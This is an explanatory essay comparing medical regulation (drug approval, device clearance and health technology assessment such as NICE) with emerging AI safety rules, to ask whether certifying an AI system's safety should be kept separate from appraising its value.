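# Should certifying an AI system as safe be kept separate from judging whether it is worth deploying?

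## How medicine divides the questions of safety, benefit and value

Safety certification is a formal finding, by a regulator or an accredited body, that a product's risks are acceptable for a stated use. Value appraisal is a judgement of whether the product is worth adopting, given its benefits, its costs and the alternatives. Governments that oversee artificial intelligence (AI) have so far put most of their effort into safety certification, or into looser duties that resemble it. Few have assigned anyone to appraise value. People disagree about whether governments should do so, and whether the appraisers should be separate from those who certify safety. Many of them draw on medicine in making their case, but medicine's arrangement differs a little from how outsiders tend to describe it.

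### Three questions about one product

A new medical product raises three questions: whether it is acceptably safe, whether it works, and whether it is worth adopting in place of what patients already get.

A diagnostic test can be safe and perfectly accurate but still be a waste of money if it changes nobody's treatment. *Beyond CE Marking* (Ntais and Talias, 2026), a review of how health systems take up medical devices, gives the example of a technically accurate diagnostic device. Its value still depends on whether doctors act differently on the result and whether patients do better because they did.

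The question "Does it work?" covers both efficacy, which is whether a product works under trial conditions, and effectiveness, which is whether it works in ordinary use. The two tend to differ widely for devices, because so much depends on who uses them. Ntais and Talias list operator skill, training, maintenance and the choice of patients among the things that can make a device perform worse in a normal hospital than in a study.

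Health technology assessment (HTA) covers the question of worth. It is the systematic study of a medical product's benefits, costs and wider effects, done to advise those who pay for care. An HTA body always compares the new product with an existing practice or product, called the comparator.

Drug regulators assess benefit as well as safety, so the popular shorthand that the regulator handles safety and the HTA body handles benefit is wrong for drugs. American law once came close to that division. A 1938 statute required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe, and only in 1962 did Congress add a requirement for substantial evidence that it was effective. But safety was always an odd thing to certify on its own, because whether a drug's harms are acceptable depends on the condition it treats. Chemotherapy that destroys the patient's immune cells is acceptable for leukaemia but not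 for a headache.

Drug regulators therefore make a single benefit-risk judgement about whether a product's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms for the intended patients. Separate institutions then judge whether the product is better than the alternatives at its cost.

### A drug on its way to the patient

Drugs reach the regulator by much the same route everywhere. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes how a firm tests a molecule on animals and then on people. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and Phase II and III trials look at safety and efficacy in people who have it. The firm submits the results in a massive dossier, which the regulator uses to decide whether the firm may market the drug. Afterwards the regulator can order more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market. Carpenter and Ezell call this approval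 regulation, meaning that the regulator both compels the testing and can veto the drug based on the results. Each power reinforces the other. Firms test carefully, and in the way the regulator wants, because they cannot sell without its consent.

Lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug from the Japanese company Eisai and its American partner Biogen, has completed that route. The main trial followed 1,795 people with early disease for 18 months. Those on the drug declined 0.45 points less than those on placebo on an 18-point scale of memory and daily function. Some people on the drug also developed swelling or bleeding in the brain.

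In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighed those two facts and gave the drug full approval in July 2023. The FDA does not consider price. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, agreed the same day to pay for the drug if the doctor entered the patient's results in a registry. The country has no national health technology assessment (HTA) body to appraise a drug's value between approval and the decision to pay for it. A private non-profit, the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, publishes value appraisals, but insurers do not have to follow them.

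In the European Union (EU), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the application and the European Commission decides whether to authorise the drug. The EMA's expert committee looked at the same trial and recommended refusal in July 2024 because it judged that the small delay did not outweigh the risk to the brain. After re-examining the case that autumn, the committee recommended approval, but only for people with at most one copy of a gene variant that makes the swelling and bleeding more likely. The Commission authorised the drug on those terms in April 2025. Price and reimbursement were then for each member state to decide.

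The division is clearest in England. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which licenses drugs for the United Kingdom, approved the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab in August 2024. On the same day, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), England's health technology assessment body, published draft guidance against using it in the National Health Service (NHS). NICE kept that position in its final draft of June 2025, which drew appeals. It reasoned that delaying the disease's progression by a few months did not justify the price of the drug and the cost of fortnightly infusions and repeated brain scans.

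The MHRA and NICE reached compatible conclusions. The MHRA found that the drug does eligible patients more good than harm, and NICE found that the NHS could do more good by spending the money elsewhere. The disagreement between the FDA and the EMA is harder to reconcile, because both were answering the same question from the same data. It suggests that weighing benefit against risk requires a value judgement about how much danger a small delay in dementia is worth, even when a separate body considers cost.

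### Why devices are different

Medical devices, including software that diagnoses or advises, face looser rules than drugs. The FDA requires evidence of safety and effectiveness for the riskiest devices, in a process much like drug approval. But most devices that need the agency's permission go through section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, under which the FDA clears a device for sale because it is substantially equivalent to one already sold.

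To establish substantial equivalence, the manufacturer names a predicate, a device already legally on the American market, and shows that the new device has the same intended use. If the technology is also the same, that is normally enough. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the difference raises no new kind of question about safety or effectiveness, and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Manufacturers can often show this with laboratory tests and no clinical trial.

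A 510(k) predicate differs from an HTA comparator, though the two are easily confused. HTA bodies compare a product with the care that patients would otherwise receive. Under 510(k), the manufacturer compares it with a similar product previously permitted for sale, which may itself have been cleared because it resembled a still older one. If the first device in the chain never helped anyone, a faithful copy can still be substantially equivalent to it.

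EU law goes further on paper. A device needs a CE mark, which shows that it meets the EU's legal requirements for sale. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a notified body, usually a private certifier under state supervision, must check the manufacturer's file. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefit to the patient. It defines clinical benefit as a measurable positive effect on health that matters to patients. But the definition includes outcomes related to diagnosis, so the maker of diagnostic software may be able to rely on accuracy as evidence of benefit. The manufacturer must also consider the available alternative treatments, though its device need not outperform them.

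This is why Ntais and Talias insist that CE marking and HTA assess different things. The CE mark covers a product's safety and performance for its intended purpose, but not whether a hospital should buy it.

All of these bodies have reviewed HeartFlow's software for coronary disease. The software uses machine learning to help build a model of a patient's heart arteries from a CT scan, then estimates how badly a narrowing restricts blood flow. Without it, a cardiologist measures this by threading a wire into the artery. The FDA first authorized the software in 2014 through the De Novo route, which is for low- and moderate-risk devices with no predicate, meaning no equivalent device already legally on the market. Later versions went through the 510(k) route, using earlier versions as predicates. The software also had a CE mark, which allowed it to be sold in both Britain and the EU.

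The FDA assessed, roughly speaking, whether the software's figure agreed with the one measured by wire. NICE considered whether the software was worth using. In 2017 it recommended the software for certain patients with chest pain, estimating that the NHS would save £214 a patient compared with other tests, largely by avoiding invasive procedures. Medicare began paying American hospitals separately for the analysis in 2018. Then FORECAST, a British trial of 1,400 patients, compared care that used the software with ordinary care. It found fewer invasive procedures but no significant saving. The software was as accurate as before, but a trial in ordinary clinics had changed the estimate of its worth.

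| | United States | European Union | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a company sell this drug? | FDA | European Commission, on the EMA's advice | MHRA |
| May a company sell this device? | FDA | Notified body, except for the lowest-risk devices | MHRA sets and enforces the rules; certifiers check the riskier devices |
| Is it worth adopting? | No national body; insurers and hospitals judge for themselves | National HTA bodies | NICE |
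| Who pays? | Medicare, other public programmes, private insurers, patients | National health services and insurers | NHS |

The table makes the system look more complete than it is. HTA developed around drugs, and Ntais and Talias point out that devices often enter hospitals by other routes: departmental purchasing, leases, donations or a surgeon's preference. Some are in routine use before any national body has looked at them. Bélisle-Pipon, Couture and colleagues (2021) reviewed the literature on AI health products in *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?* and found this especially common among those products. Health systems adopt them within months of their development, whereas drugs take years, and a significant number never undergo HTA, most noticeably in the United States.

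The EU has begun to fill part of the gap. Since January 2025, its member states have carried out joint clinical assessments, which compare a new product's effects with those of existing treatment. According to Ntais and Talias, these started with new cancer medicines and advanced therapies such as gene therapy, and were due to cover selected high-risk devices from 2026. National bodies still decide whether the difference is worth paying for.

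### What AI rules certify now

Outside medicine, the nearest thing to a CE route for AI is the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems by the harm they could cause. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, a use is high-risk if it can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples include programs that score exams, sort job applications or rate people for credit. Before selling such a system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check against requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. In many cases the provider does this assessment itself.

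The accuracy requirement partly addresses whether the system works. But a company selling a program that sorts job applications does not have to compare it with the method it replaces, or show that employers end up with better staff or applicants with fairer treatment.

These duties also do not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law was published on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and took effect three days later (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing, updated in October, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act itself lists and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late.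 By October only one, on quality management, had appeared.

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini, can be put to many uses and is not sold for one stated purpose. The Act's chapter on these models has applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how to do so. A developer that signs the code decides in advance which risks it will accept and checks the model against them before release. The Commission treats the code as a practical way to comply, but according to the European Parliament briefing, signing it does not bring the legal presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested such a standard for general-purpose models.

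American rules are less extensive. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. No Californian law requires developers to undergo an audit or sets a standard that a model must meet before release, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone further, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 kept that bill's concern with catastrophic risk but dropped the requirement that a third party determine safety, as Seth and Sankarapu (2026) describe in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise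 Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The main federal instrument is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to build a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no power to license models or require advance clearance. The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

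Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have also agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An audit under these terms falls short of safety certification because nobody has to find the risks acceptable before the product is released.

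All of this is about harm. Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 governance instruments from around the world and found much the same contents in the seven they examined most closely: risk management, testing, incident reporting and conformity assessment. They were studying whether regulators can verify safety claims and had no particular reason to look for a test of benefit, so its absence from their list is only suggestive. Still, where the texts do mention benefit, the drafters mostly take it for granted. The June order, for example, tells agencies to help rural hospitals and community banks get advanced models but doesn't require anyone to check whether the models benefit them.

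Some early proposals covered benefit as well as risk. At a congressional hearing in 2023, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called for an FDA-like regime and spoke of "balancing risks and benefit", a phrase Carpenter and Ezell quote. Testing and audits have made some headway since then, but the weighing of benefit has mostly disappeared. There are four competing positions on whether that matters.

- **Safety alone:** a public body should certify that an AI system's risks are acceptable and leave buyers to decide whether it is worth having.
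- **Two judgements:** one body should certify safety and a separate one, modelled on HTA, should appraise value for those who pay or deploy.
- **One judgement:** a single regulator should weigh benefit against risk, as drug regulators do, because nobody can say how much risk is acceptable without knowing what it buys.
- **Wanted first:** the people a system would affect should decide whether they want it at all before anyone spends effort on making it safe.

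## The case for certifying safety alone and leaving worth to buyers

Supporters of certifying safety alone argue that the state may block a sale to protect third parties, but should leave buyers to judge whether a product is worth buying. A law firm that buys a useless contract-drafting program loses some money and can cancel the subscription. If an AI model helps someone design a pathogen, the people who fall ill had no say in the purchase.

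Supporters of certifying safety alone also doubt that any official could know what a product is worth. A transcription program might save a doctor an hour a day and be no use to a novelist, and each can find out by trying it. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that this kind of knowledge is scattered among millions of people and never reaches a central office. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, also argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that regulators often know too little to settle complicated economic trade-offs.

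Officials also have their own incentives to delay approval. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), the political scientist David Seidman quotes a head of the FDA who could not find a single congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings into approvals were too frequent to count. People injured by a drug can testify, but people who die before a drug is approved usually don't know that it would have saved them. Requiring officials to certify benefit as well as safety gives them another reason to delay.

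Waiting also suits large companies better than small ones. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main cost of approval regulation is the experiments firms must run beforehand, not the agency's decision. An established company can pay for years of trials before its first sale, but a start-up often can't. If the state dropped the test of benefit, firms would avoid a good part of that cost.

### American drug law before and after 1962

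The safety-only drug law of 1938 is a test of this view. Congress passed it a year after a toxic medicine, elixir sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans. A company sent the FDA its evidence that a drug was safe and could sell it unless the agency objected within sixty days. The FDA approved drugs on that basis even when the evidence did not support the maker's claims about what they could treat, according to the Heritage Foundation's *FDA Reform*.

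The FDA found that it couldn't judge a drug's safety without sometimes considering its efficacy. Its commissioner, George Larrick, told Congress in 1964 that under the dictionary meaning of "safety" the agency would have had to ban insulin. For lifesaving drugs it therefore considered whether the drug worked, but it had no power to demand evidence of efficacy.

Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, ended this arrangement. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept it off the American market because she thought the testing inadequate. Some 20,000 Americans still took it as an "experimental" drug, which the law let doctors hand out almost without supervision, and Seidman counts ten babies born with deformities as a result. Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962, which required companies to prove efficacy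 through well-controlled studies and to get the FDA's permission before testing a drug on people.

Defenders of certifying safety alone think Congress drew the wrong lesson from thalidomide, and they have a point. The drug worked well as a sedative, so an efficacy test would not have stopped it. *Regulation* (2024), the magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, quotes two drug researchers who believe thalidomide would have reached American patients even under the 1962 rules.

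The amendments certainly made applications longer. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and more than 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

### What Peltzman measured

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate the value of the 1962 law in dollars. He reasoned that if companies had been overselling useless drugs before the law, doctors would have prescribed too much of a new drug at first and cut back once they saw it fail. He therefore estimated the demand curve for new drugs (how much doctors would prescribe at each price) shortly after launch and again four years later. The two curves were much the same. Peltzman concluded that doctors had wasted little on drugs that didn't work, so the law could save them little, about $100 million a year by his estimate.

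Peltzman found that the costs were larger. The number of new drug substances reaching the American market fell from about 50 a year in the late 1950s to about 17 a year in the late 1960s. To separate the law's effect from other causes, he modelled how innovation responded to growing demand for medicines before 1962 and showed that the relationship changed afterwards. He measured the loss in consumer surplus, the difference between the most that buyers would have paid and what they did pay. By this measure, fewer drugs and less information about them cost consumers $300–400 million a year, and weaker price competition cost another $50 million.

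Subtracting the saving leaves a net loss of $250–350 million a year. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Peltzman compared this loss to a 5–10% tax on every prescription sold.

The Senate held hearings that year, partly to discredit Peltzman. FDA officials objected that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, which his model already allowed for. They also argued that he should have counted only important new drugs, whose number had held roughly steady for 22 years. Peltzman later replied that "important" was subjective, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's list showed a statistically significant change.

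Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, demanded that Peltzman name one valuable drug that Americans were missing. Peltzman declined to argue pharmacology, though he mentioned two British heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, addressed the question by comparing the drugs introduced in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971. For most of that period, Britain relied on a voluntary committee concerned mainly with safety. Wardell judged that the United States had lost more than it gained from its greater caution. In 1974, the director of the FDA's drugs bureau conceded that some of the missing drugs were potential improvements and that the law's standards made a lag inevitable.

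Practolol turned out to be an unlucky example. Its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s because it had damaged patients' eyes.

Nelson's better objection was to the demand curves. He cited a drug that doctors prescribed often, although most experts thought they should hardly use it at all, and asked whether sales were any guide to scientific merit. Peltzman answered that if a drug was a real advance, somebody ought to be buying it. That is reasonable, but his method also requires doctors to stop buying a drug that doesn't work within four years. If they never find out that it doesn't work, demand for it stays as steady as demand for a good drug, and the method measures no waste.

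Peltzman's figure is also hard to use against efficacy rules in particular, because he estimated the cost of the whole 1962 law, including its new controls on human testing and limits on what companies could claim. A strict safety regulator might well want the controls on human testing. Dropping only the proof of efficacy would therefore save less than his total, though nobody knows how much less. An economist on a later government review panel thought the available evidence could not support a firm judgement about the law's overall effect on consumers.

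More recent work on the costs of drug regulation has the same limitation. In *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), the economist Casey Mulligan finds unprecedented net benefits from the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. But those vaccines had gone through efficacy trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. His finding supports faster decisions, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if regulators stopped asking whether a product works.

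### What the FDA found when it looked back

The 1962 law also required the FDA to evaluate the effectiveness of drugs it had approved on safety alone since 1938. This review directly tested how well the market had weeded out useless drugs. In 1966 the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to convene expert panels, which reviewed more than 3,400 drugs and over 16,000 therapeutic claims made by their manufacturers. The FDA then ruled on the drugs through the Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI). By 1984 it had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051, or about 31%, not effective. The other 167 were still pending.

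Doctors had been free to judge these drugs for up to 24 years, and they widely prescribed some that later failed the expert panels' review. Upjohn's Panalba, for example, combined two antibiotics, and the panels found that the second added risk without adding benefit. Upjohn fought the FDA in court to keep selling Panalba, and lost in 1970.

The 31% may include some drugs that worked, because a verdict of "not effective" meant only that a drug lacked substantial evidence for its claims, and the maker of an old, cheap medicine had little reason to pay for new trials. The count also gives a rarely used drug the same weight as a best-seller. For these reasons, we can't tell from DESI how much money or health Americans lost. But it does undermine the assumption behind Peltzman's small estimate of waste, which is that doctors will notice within a few years when a drug fails.

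It also shows how hard it is to check products' benefits after letting them onto the market. The latest final decision on the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* page is from May 2026 and concerns hormone tablets whose docket number dates from 1976. A few cases are still open, and FDA policy allows the drugs involved to stay on the market in the meantime.

### Proposals for AI that ask only about safety

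The best-known people now calling for an "FDA for AI" mostly want a regulator like the FDA of 1938, which required proof that a drug was safe but not that it worked. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, made the comparison on a podcast broadcast on 6 October 2026. He wants AI companies to prove to a regulator that a product is safe before they release it. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), reports his remark that a drug company does about a billion dollars' worth of work to persuade the FDA, and that AI should face at least such a requirement. But much of that money goes on late-stage trials that test whether the drug works, which Hinton did not ask of AI.

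The omission seems to follow from Hinton's view, reported in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), that AI is already too valuable to science, medicine and education for anyone to stop it. He thinks the burden of proof should shift so that developers no longer judge their own systems.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, is more detailed and bases its proposal on aviation. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested by a government agency or an authorised private body for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only on those four grounds, with safeguards against political favouritism, and a model that passed would need no further justification.

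Certifying safety alone works well in aviation because airlines are such capable buyers. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies that an airliner is fit to fly and leaves the airline to decide whether to buy it. Airlines employ engineers, measure fuel use on every flight and know what a rival aircraft would cost them, but few buyers of AI are as well equipped to judge what they are buying.

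Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and slower development at the frontier. Amodei does not ask whether AI's benefits are worth its risks because, he argues, that question treats the risk as fixed when developers and governments can reduce it. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a single verdict on AI as a whole, but it is less useful to a regulator assessing one finished model. Amodei accepts that the risk will never reach zero, so somebody must still decide how much of it to tolerate.

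Amodei has little doubt about the benefits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares many of Amodei's fears, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei is also chief executive of Anthropic, which sells these models, so he has an obvious interest in a regulator that doesn't assess their benefits. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and the same proposal would let the government block Anthropic's own releases.

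### Critics who would drop the safety gate too

Some who share the distrust of officials think it also counts against safety certification. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responds to Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, who said the administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe", like drugs. Its leading example is the beta blocker propranolol, which the FDA approved three years after Europeans could get it. The essay adds that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop and register, whereas AI models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months, so a similar process could take longer than a model stays in use. It also argues that such a process would favour incumbents and might violate the American constitution's protection of speech, because the regulator would be licensing a tool that produces speech.

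Peltzman would probably have sympathised, since he thought Americans might be better off accepting a higher chance of another thalidomide in return for faster medical advances. But drugs are an imperfect comparison for AI. Economists can estimate the harm done by delaying beta blockers because trials have since measured the drugs' effects. Nobody has a comparable estimate for going a few months without a new AI model.

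The essay also argues that any safety evaluation must count the benefits lost through delay. A regulator that did this would have to estimate how much good the model would do, a task that safety certification was supposed to spare officials.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute is worried about favouritism. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), he expects any vetting agency to fall under the influence of the industry or to punish companies that the government dislikes. His example is from the summer of 2026. The White House's testing scheme was supposed to be voluntary, but when Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the government restricted them under export-control law. Anthropic shut the models down for weeks, and nobody outside knew what had made them too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Londoño concludes that this approach may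 be worse than an FDA for AI, because the FDA at least must give technical reasons and follow a set process. He wants Congress to write a law limited to significant risks.

A serious concern for defenders of certifying safety alone is that asking officials just whether a system is safe limits their discretion only if someone has written down what counts as a pass.

### Can buyers judge AI?

If the state certifies only safety, everything else depends on buyers being able to tell good products from bad ones. They can inspect a chair before paying and judge a restaurant after the meal. But they can't judge the quality of what economists call credence goods, even after using them. In car repair, the standard example, the driver can tell that the car runs but never learns whether it needed the new part.

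Many medicines are credence goods. Most people with a cold recover whatever they take, so a doctor who sees them recover learns little about the drug without a comparison group. Seidman adds that patients leave the choice to doctors, who neither pay for the drug nor suffer its effects, and who get much of their information from the manufacturer. This explains much of what DESI found.

Some AI products produce output that users can easily check. A programmer can run a piece of code to see whether it works, and a bilingual reader can check a translation. But people who ask a chatbot whether to see a doctor about a lump, or whether a lease is fair, usually can't check the answer, because people who could would have less need to ask.

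Even experts can misjudge what a tool does for them. In 2025 the research group METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers, allowing AI on some of their tasks and forbidding it on others. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is out of date. The developers' misjudgment is harder to dismiss, because they were skilled people assessing their own work.

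Companies ought to do better, since they keep accounts. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit at all, a share that had not grown since the previous survey. Some of the rest may be buying AI that does nothing for them, while others may have gains that are too small or recent to measure, or that competition has passed on to customers. A defender of certifying safety alone can fairly say that companies are still experimenting and will drop what doesn't pay. But most cannot yet see an effect on their profits, so their continued spending is weak evidence that the products are worth the money.

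Schools are in an even worse position, because the district chooses the software but pupils live with the consequences, which may take years to appear. Districts also have little research to guide them. A Stanford review reported by *Education Week* in November 2026 examined 1,686 papers on AI in schools and found only 52, about 3%, that could test cause and effect. In those, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. When AI does the work, a class may finish its essays faster, and a head teacher could easily mistake that for success.

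The same problem is worse with hiring software. An employer can see how the people it hires perform, but not how the rejected applicants would have done, and the applicants never chose the program. Safety regulators could treat a wrongful rejection as a harm to a third party, but they would then need to know how accurately the program selects people and whether the old method was any better. The FDA under Larrick similarly had to ask whether insulin worked before it could call it safe.

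Supporters of certifying safety alone can accept most of this without giving up their main point. If buyers lack information, someone can test the products and publish the results without the power to ban anything.

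## The case for two separate judgements, on the model of health technology assessment

England has had a body of roughly that kind, NICE, since 1999. NICE publishes its verdicts and reasons but cannot ban a product or stop a private clinic from buying it. Supporters of two separate judgements on AI would set up a similar body alongside the safety regulator.

NICE has more power than a consumer magazine, because the NHS in England has a legal duty to pay for drugs that NICE recommends through a technology appraisal, the process it uses mainly for medicines. Most of its guidance on devices and software is only advice.

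### How NICE assesses a product

NICE (2025) has a manual for evaluating devices and software, including AI. The first stage, scoping, takes about ten weeks. In this stage, NICE decides which patients to consider (the population), which products to evaluate (the intervention), what to compare those products with (the comparator) and which results count (the outcomes).

In April 2026, for instance, NICE published *Artificial Intelligence technologies to assist histopathology for prostate cancer diagnosis*, the scope for assessing AI programs that help pathologists read prostate biopsies. The population is adults who have had a needle biopsy for suspected prostate cancer and are waiting for a first diagnosis. The intervention is any of eight named programs that find and grade cancer on a digital image of the tissue. The comparator is a pathologist working without AI. The outcomes include survival,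 quality of life and unnecessary treatment, as well as accuracy and reading time. Costs include staff training, data storage and treating cancers that were missed the first time.

At least two of the eight products had no CE mark when NICE published the scope. NICE can start work before a certifier has finished, although its guidance will cover only the uses that the mark allows.

The second stage, assessment, takes between 12 and 30 weeks. An outside team, usually from a university, searches for studies, judges their quality and considers whether the results would hold in the NHS. Few trials of diagnostic products follow patients from the test to recovery or death, so the team often has to link several studies and justify each link. One study might show how many more cancers doctors find with the software, another how they treat cancers found at that stage, and a third how long the patients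 live.

The team then builds an economic model to estimate the total costs and health gained for a group of patients with the product and without it. The usual unit of health is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A year in full health is one QALY, and so are two years in a condition that people rate half as good as full health. The team reruns the model with different assumptions to see which ones change the result.

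The work up to this point is technical. In the last stage, appraisal, an independent committee decides what the NHS should do about the findings. Its members read the team's report, question doctors and patients, and hear from the companies. They can reject the team's preferred version of the model. They also consider what the model leaves out, such as whether a product would widen or narrow health inequalities.

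HTA bodies separate assessment from appraisal because people who agree on the evidence can still disagree about what to do. Researchers can estimate how many months of life a product adds, but they have no special authority to say what the NHS should give up to pay for it.

The committee can reach four verdicts on a product it is considering for routine use. It can recommend the product outright, or for a fixed period while the company collects missing evidence. It can restrict the product to research, which core NHS funds don't pay for. Or it can advise the NHS not to use it.

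### Pricing an AI tool that triages patients

The main result of the economic model is the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, the added cost of a product divided by the QALYs it adds:

(cost with the product − cost with the comparator) ÷ (QALYs with the product − QALYs with the comparator)

Suppose a company sells an AI tool that picks out which patients a specialist should see first. It costs £40 a patient, and the NHS would use it on 10,000 patients, which comes to £400,000. With the tool, doctors catch a disease earlier in ten of those patients, and each gains two years of life at three quarters of full health. That makes 15 QALYs, at about £26,700 per QALY.

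Whether that is good value depends partly on which process the tool goes through. Under its manual for devices and software, NICE generally treats anything below £20,000 per QALY as cost-effective. Above that, the committee wants increasingly strong reasons to recommend a product, especially beyond £30,000. NICE has raised the range for technology appraisals to £25,000 to £35,000, and its committees began using it in April 2026. When it announced the change, NICE was still waiting for the government to decide whether the rest of its guidance would also use the new range.

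The invented tool would therefore be two thirds of the way up the old range but near the bottom of the new one. The company would have to cut its price to £30 a patient to reach £20,000 per QALY, but only to £37.50 to reach £25,000. This already matters for real AI products, because NICE has begun to put a small number of high-impact health technologies through technology appraisal so that the NHS will pay for them as it does for medicines.

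If the tool adds no QALYs, the NHS has no reason to pay for it, however safe it is, unless it saves money elsewhere. If it saved £10 of a specialist's time per patient, the NHS could reasonably pay up to £10 per patient.

The same calculation can show how much benefit the tool must provide. At £40 a patient, it must add at least 20 QALYs to meet the £20,000 limit. NICE calls this a switching value because the decision would change at that point. For software that companies update often, NICE can publish the performance that later versions must maintain to remain good value, so it need not repeat the full assessment for every release.

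The threshold is a political choice. Ministers have had the power to set it since March 2026, according to the health department's page on the reform, *Changes to NICE regulations* (DHSC, 2025). Drug companies welcomed the higher range. Their trade body estimates that 15,000 more patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*).

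But the NHS would have to take that money from other care. The health department, drawing on research at the University of York, has assumed in its own calculations that the NHS produces an extra QALY for about every £15,000 it spends. If that is right, spending £400,000 on the invented tool would gain 15 QALYs for its patients, while other patients would lose about 27.

### NICE's verdicts on AI for X-rays

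In September 2023, NICE published its assessment of programs that look for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays. It had considered 14 products for use on X-rays requested by GPs, with a radiologist or radiographer still reading every image. Some NHS hospitals were already using such software.

NICE had no evidence for ten of the 14. The studies of the other four looked back at old images, and some left out the poor-quality ones. Most didn't make clear where the patients had come from. This matters because patients already in hospital tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to see on an X-ray. Two studies timed the readers, and neither suggested that the software made them faster.

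The committee restricted the software to research. NICE explained that doctors using it might miss cancers or send healthy people for CT scans, and that the NHS could pay for those scans as well as for the software. Hospitals that already had it could keep using it only if they evaluated it properly.

The committee hoped for better evidence from LungIMPACT, a trial then under way. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysing 93,326 X-rays from five NHS trusts. The software ran throughout the trial, but it moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue only on randomly chosen days.

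On those days, the median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34, but the researchers detected no further benefit to patients. Among patients who had a CT scan, the median wait was 53 days with or without prioritisation. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with it and 46 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The tool already had a CE mark, and earlier tests had found it accurate, according to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, a study of staff and patient experiences that ran alongside the trial.

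Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, told his hospital trust, UCLH (2026), that the delays came after the X-ray report, in arranging the scan, the clinic appointment and the specialists' meeting. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, radiographers read X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious results for a CT scan the same day. That cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32. Faster reading can help, but only if the hospital has a scanner free.

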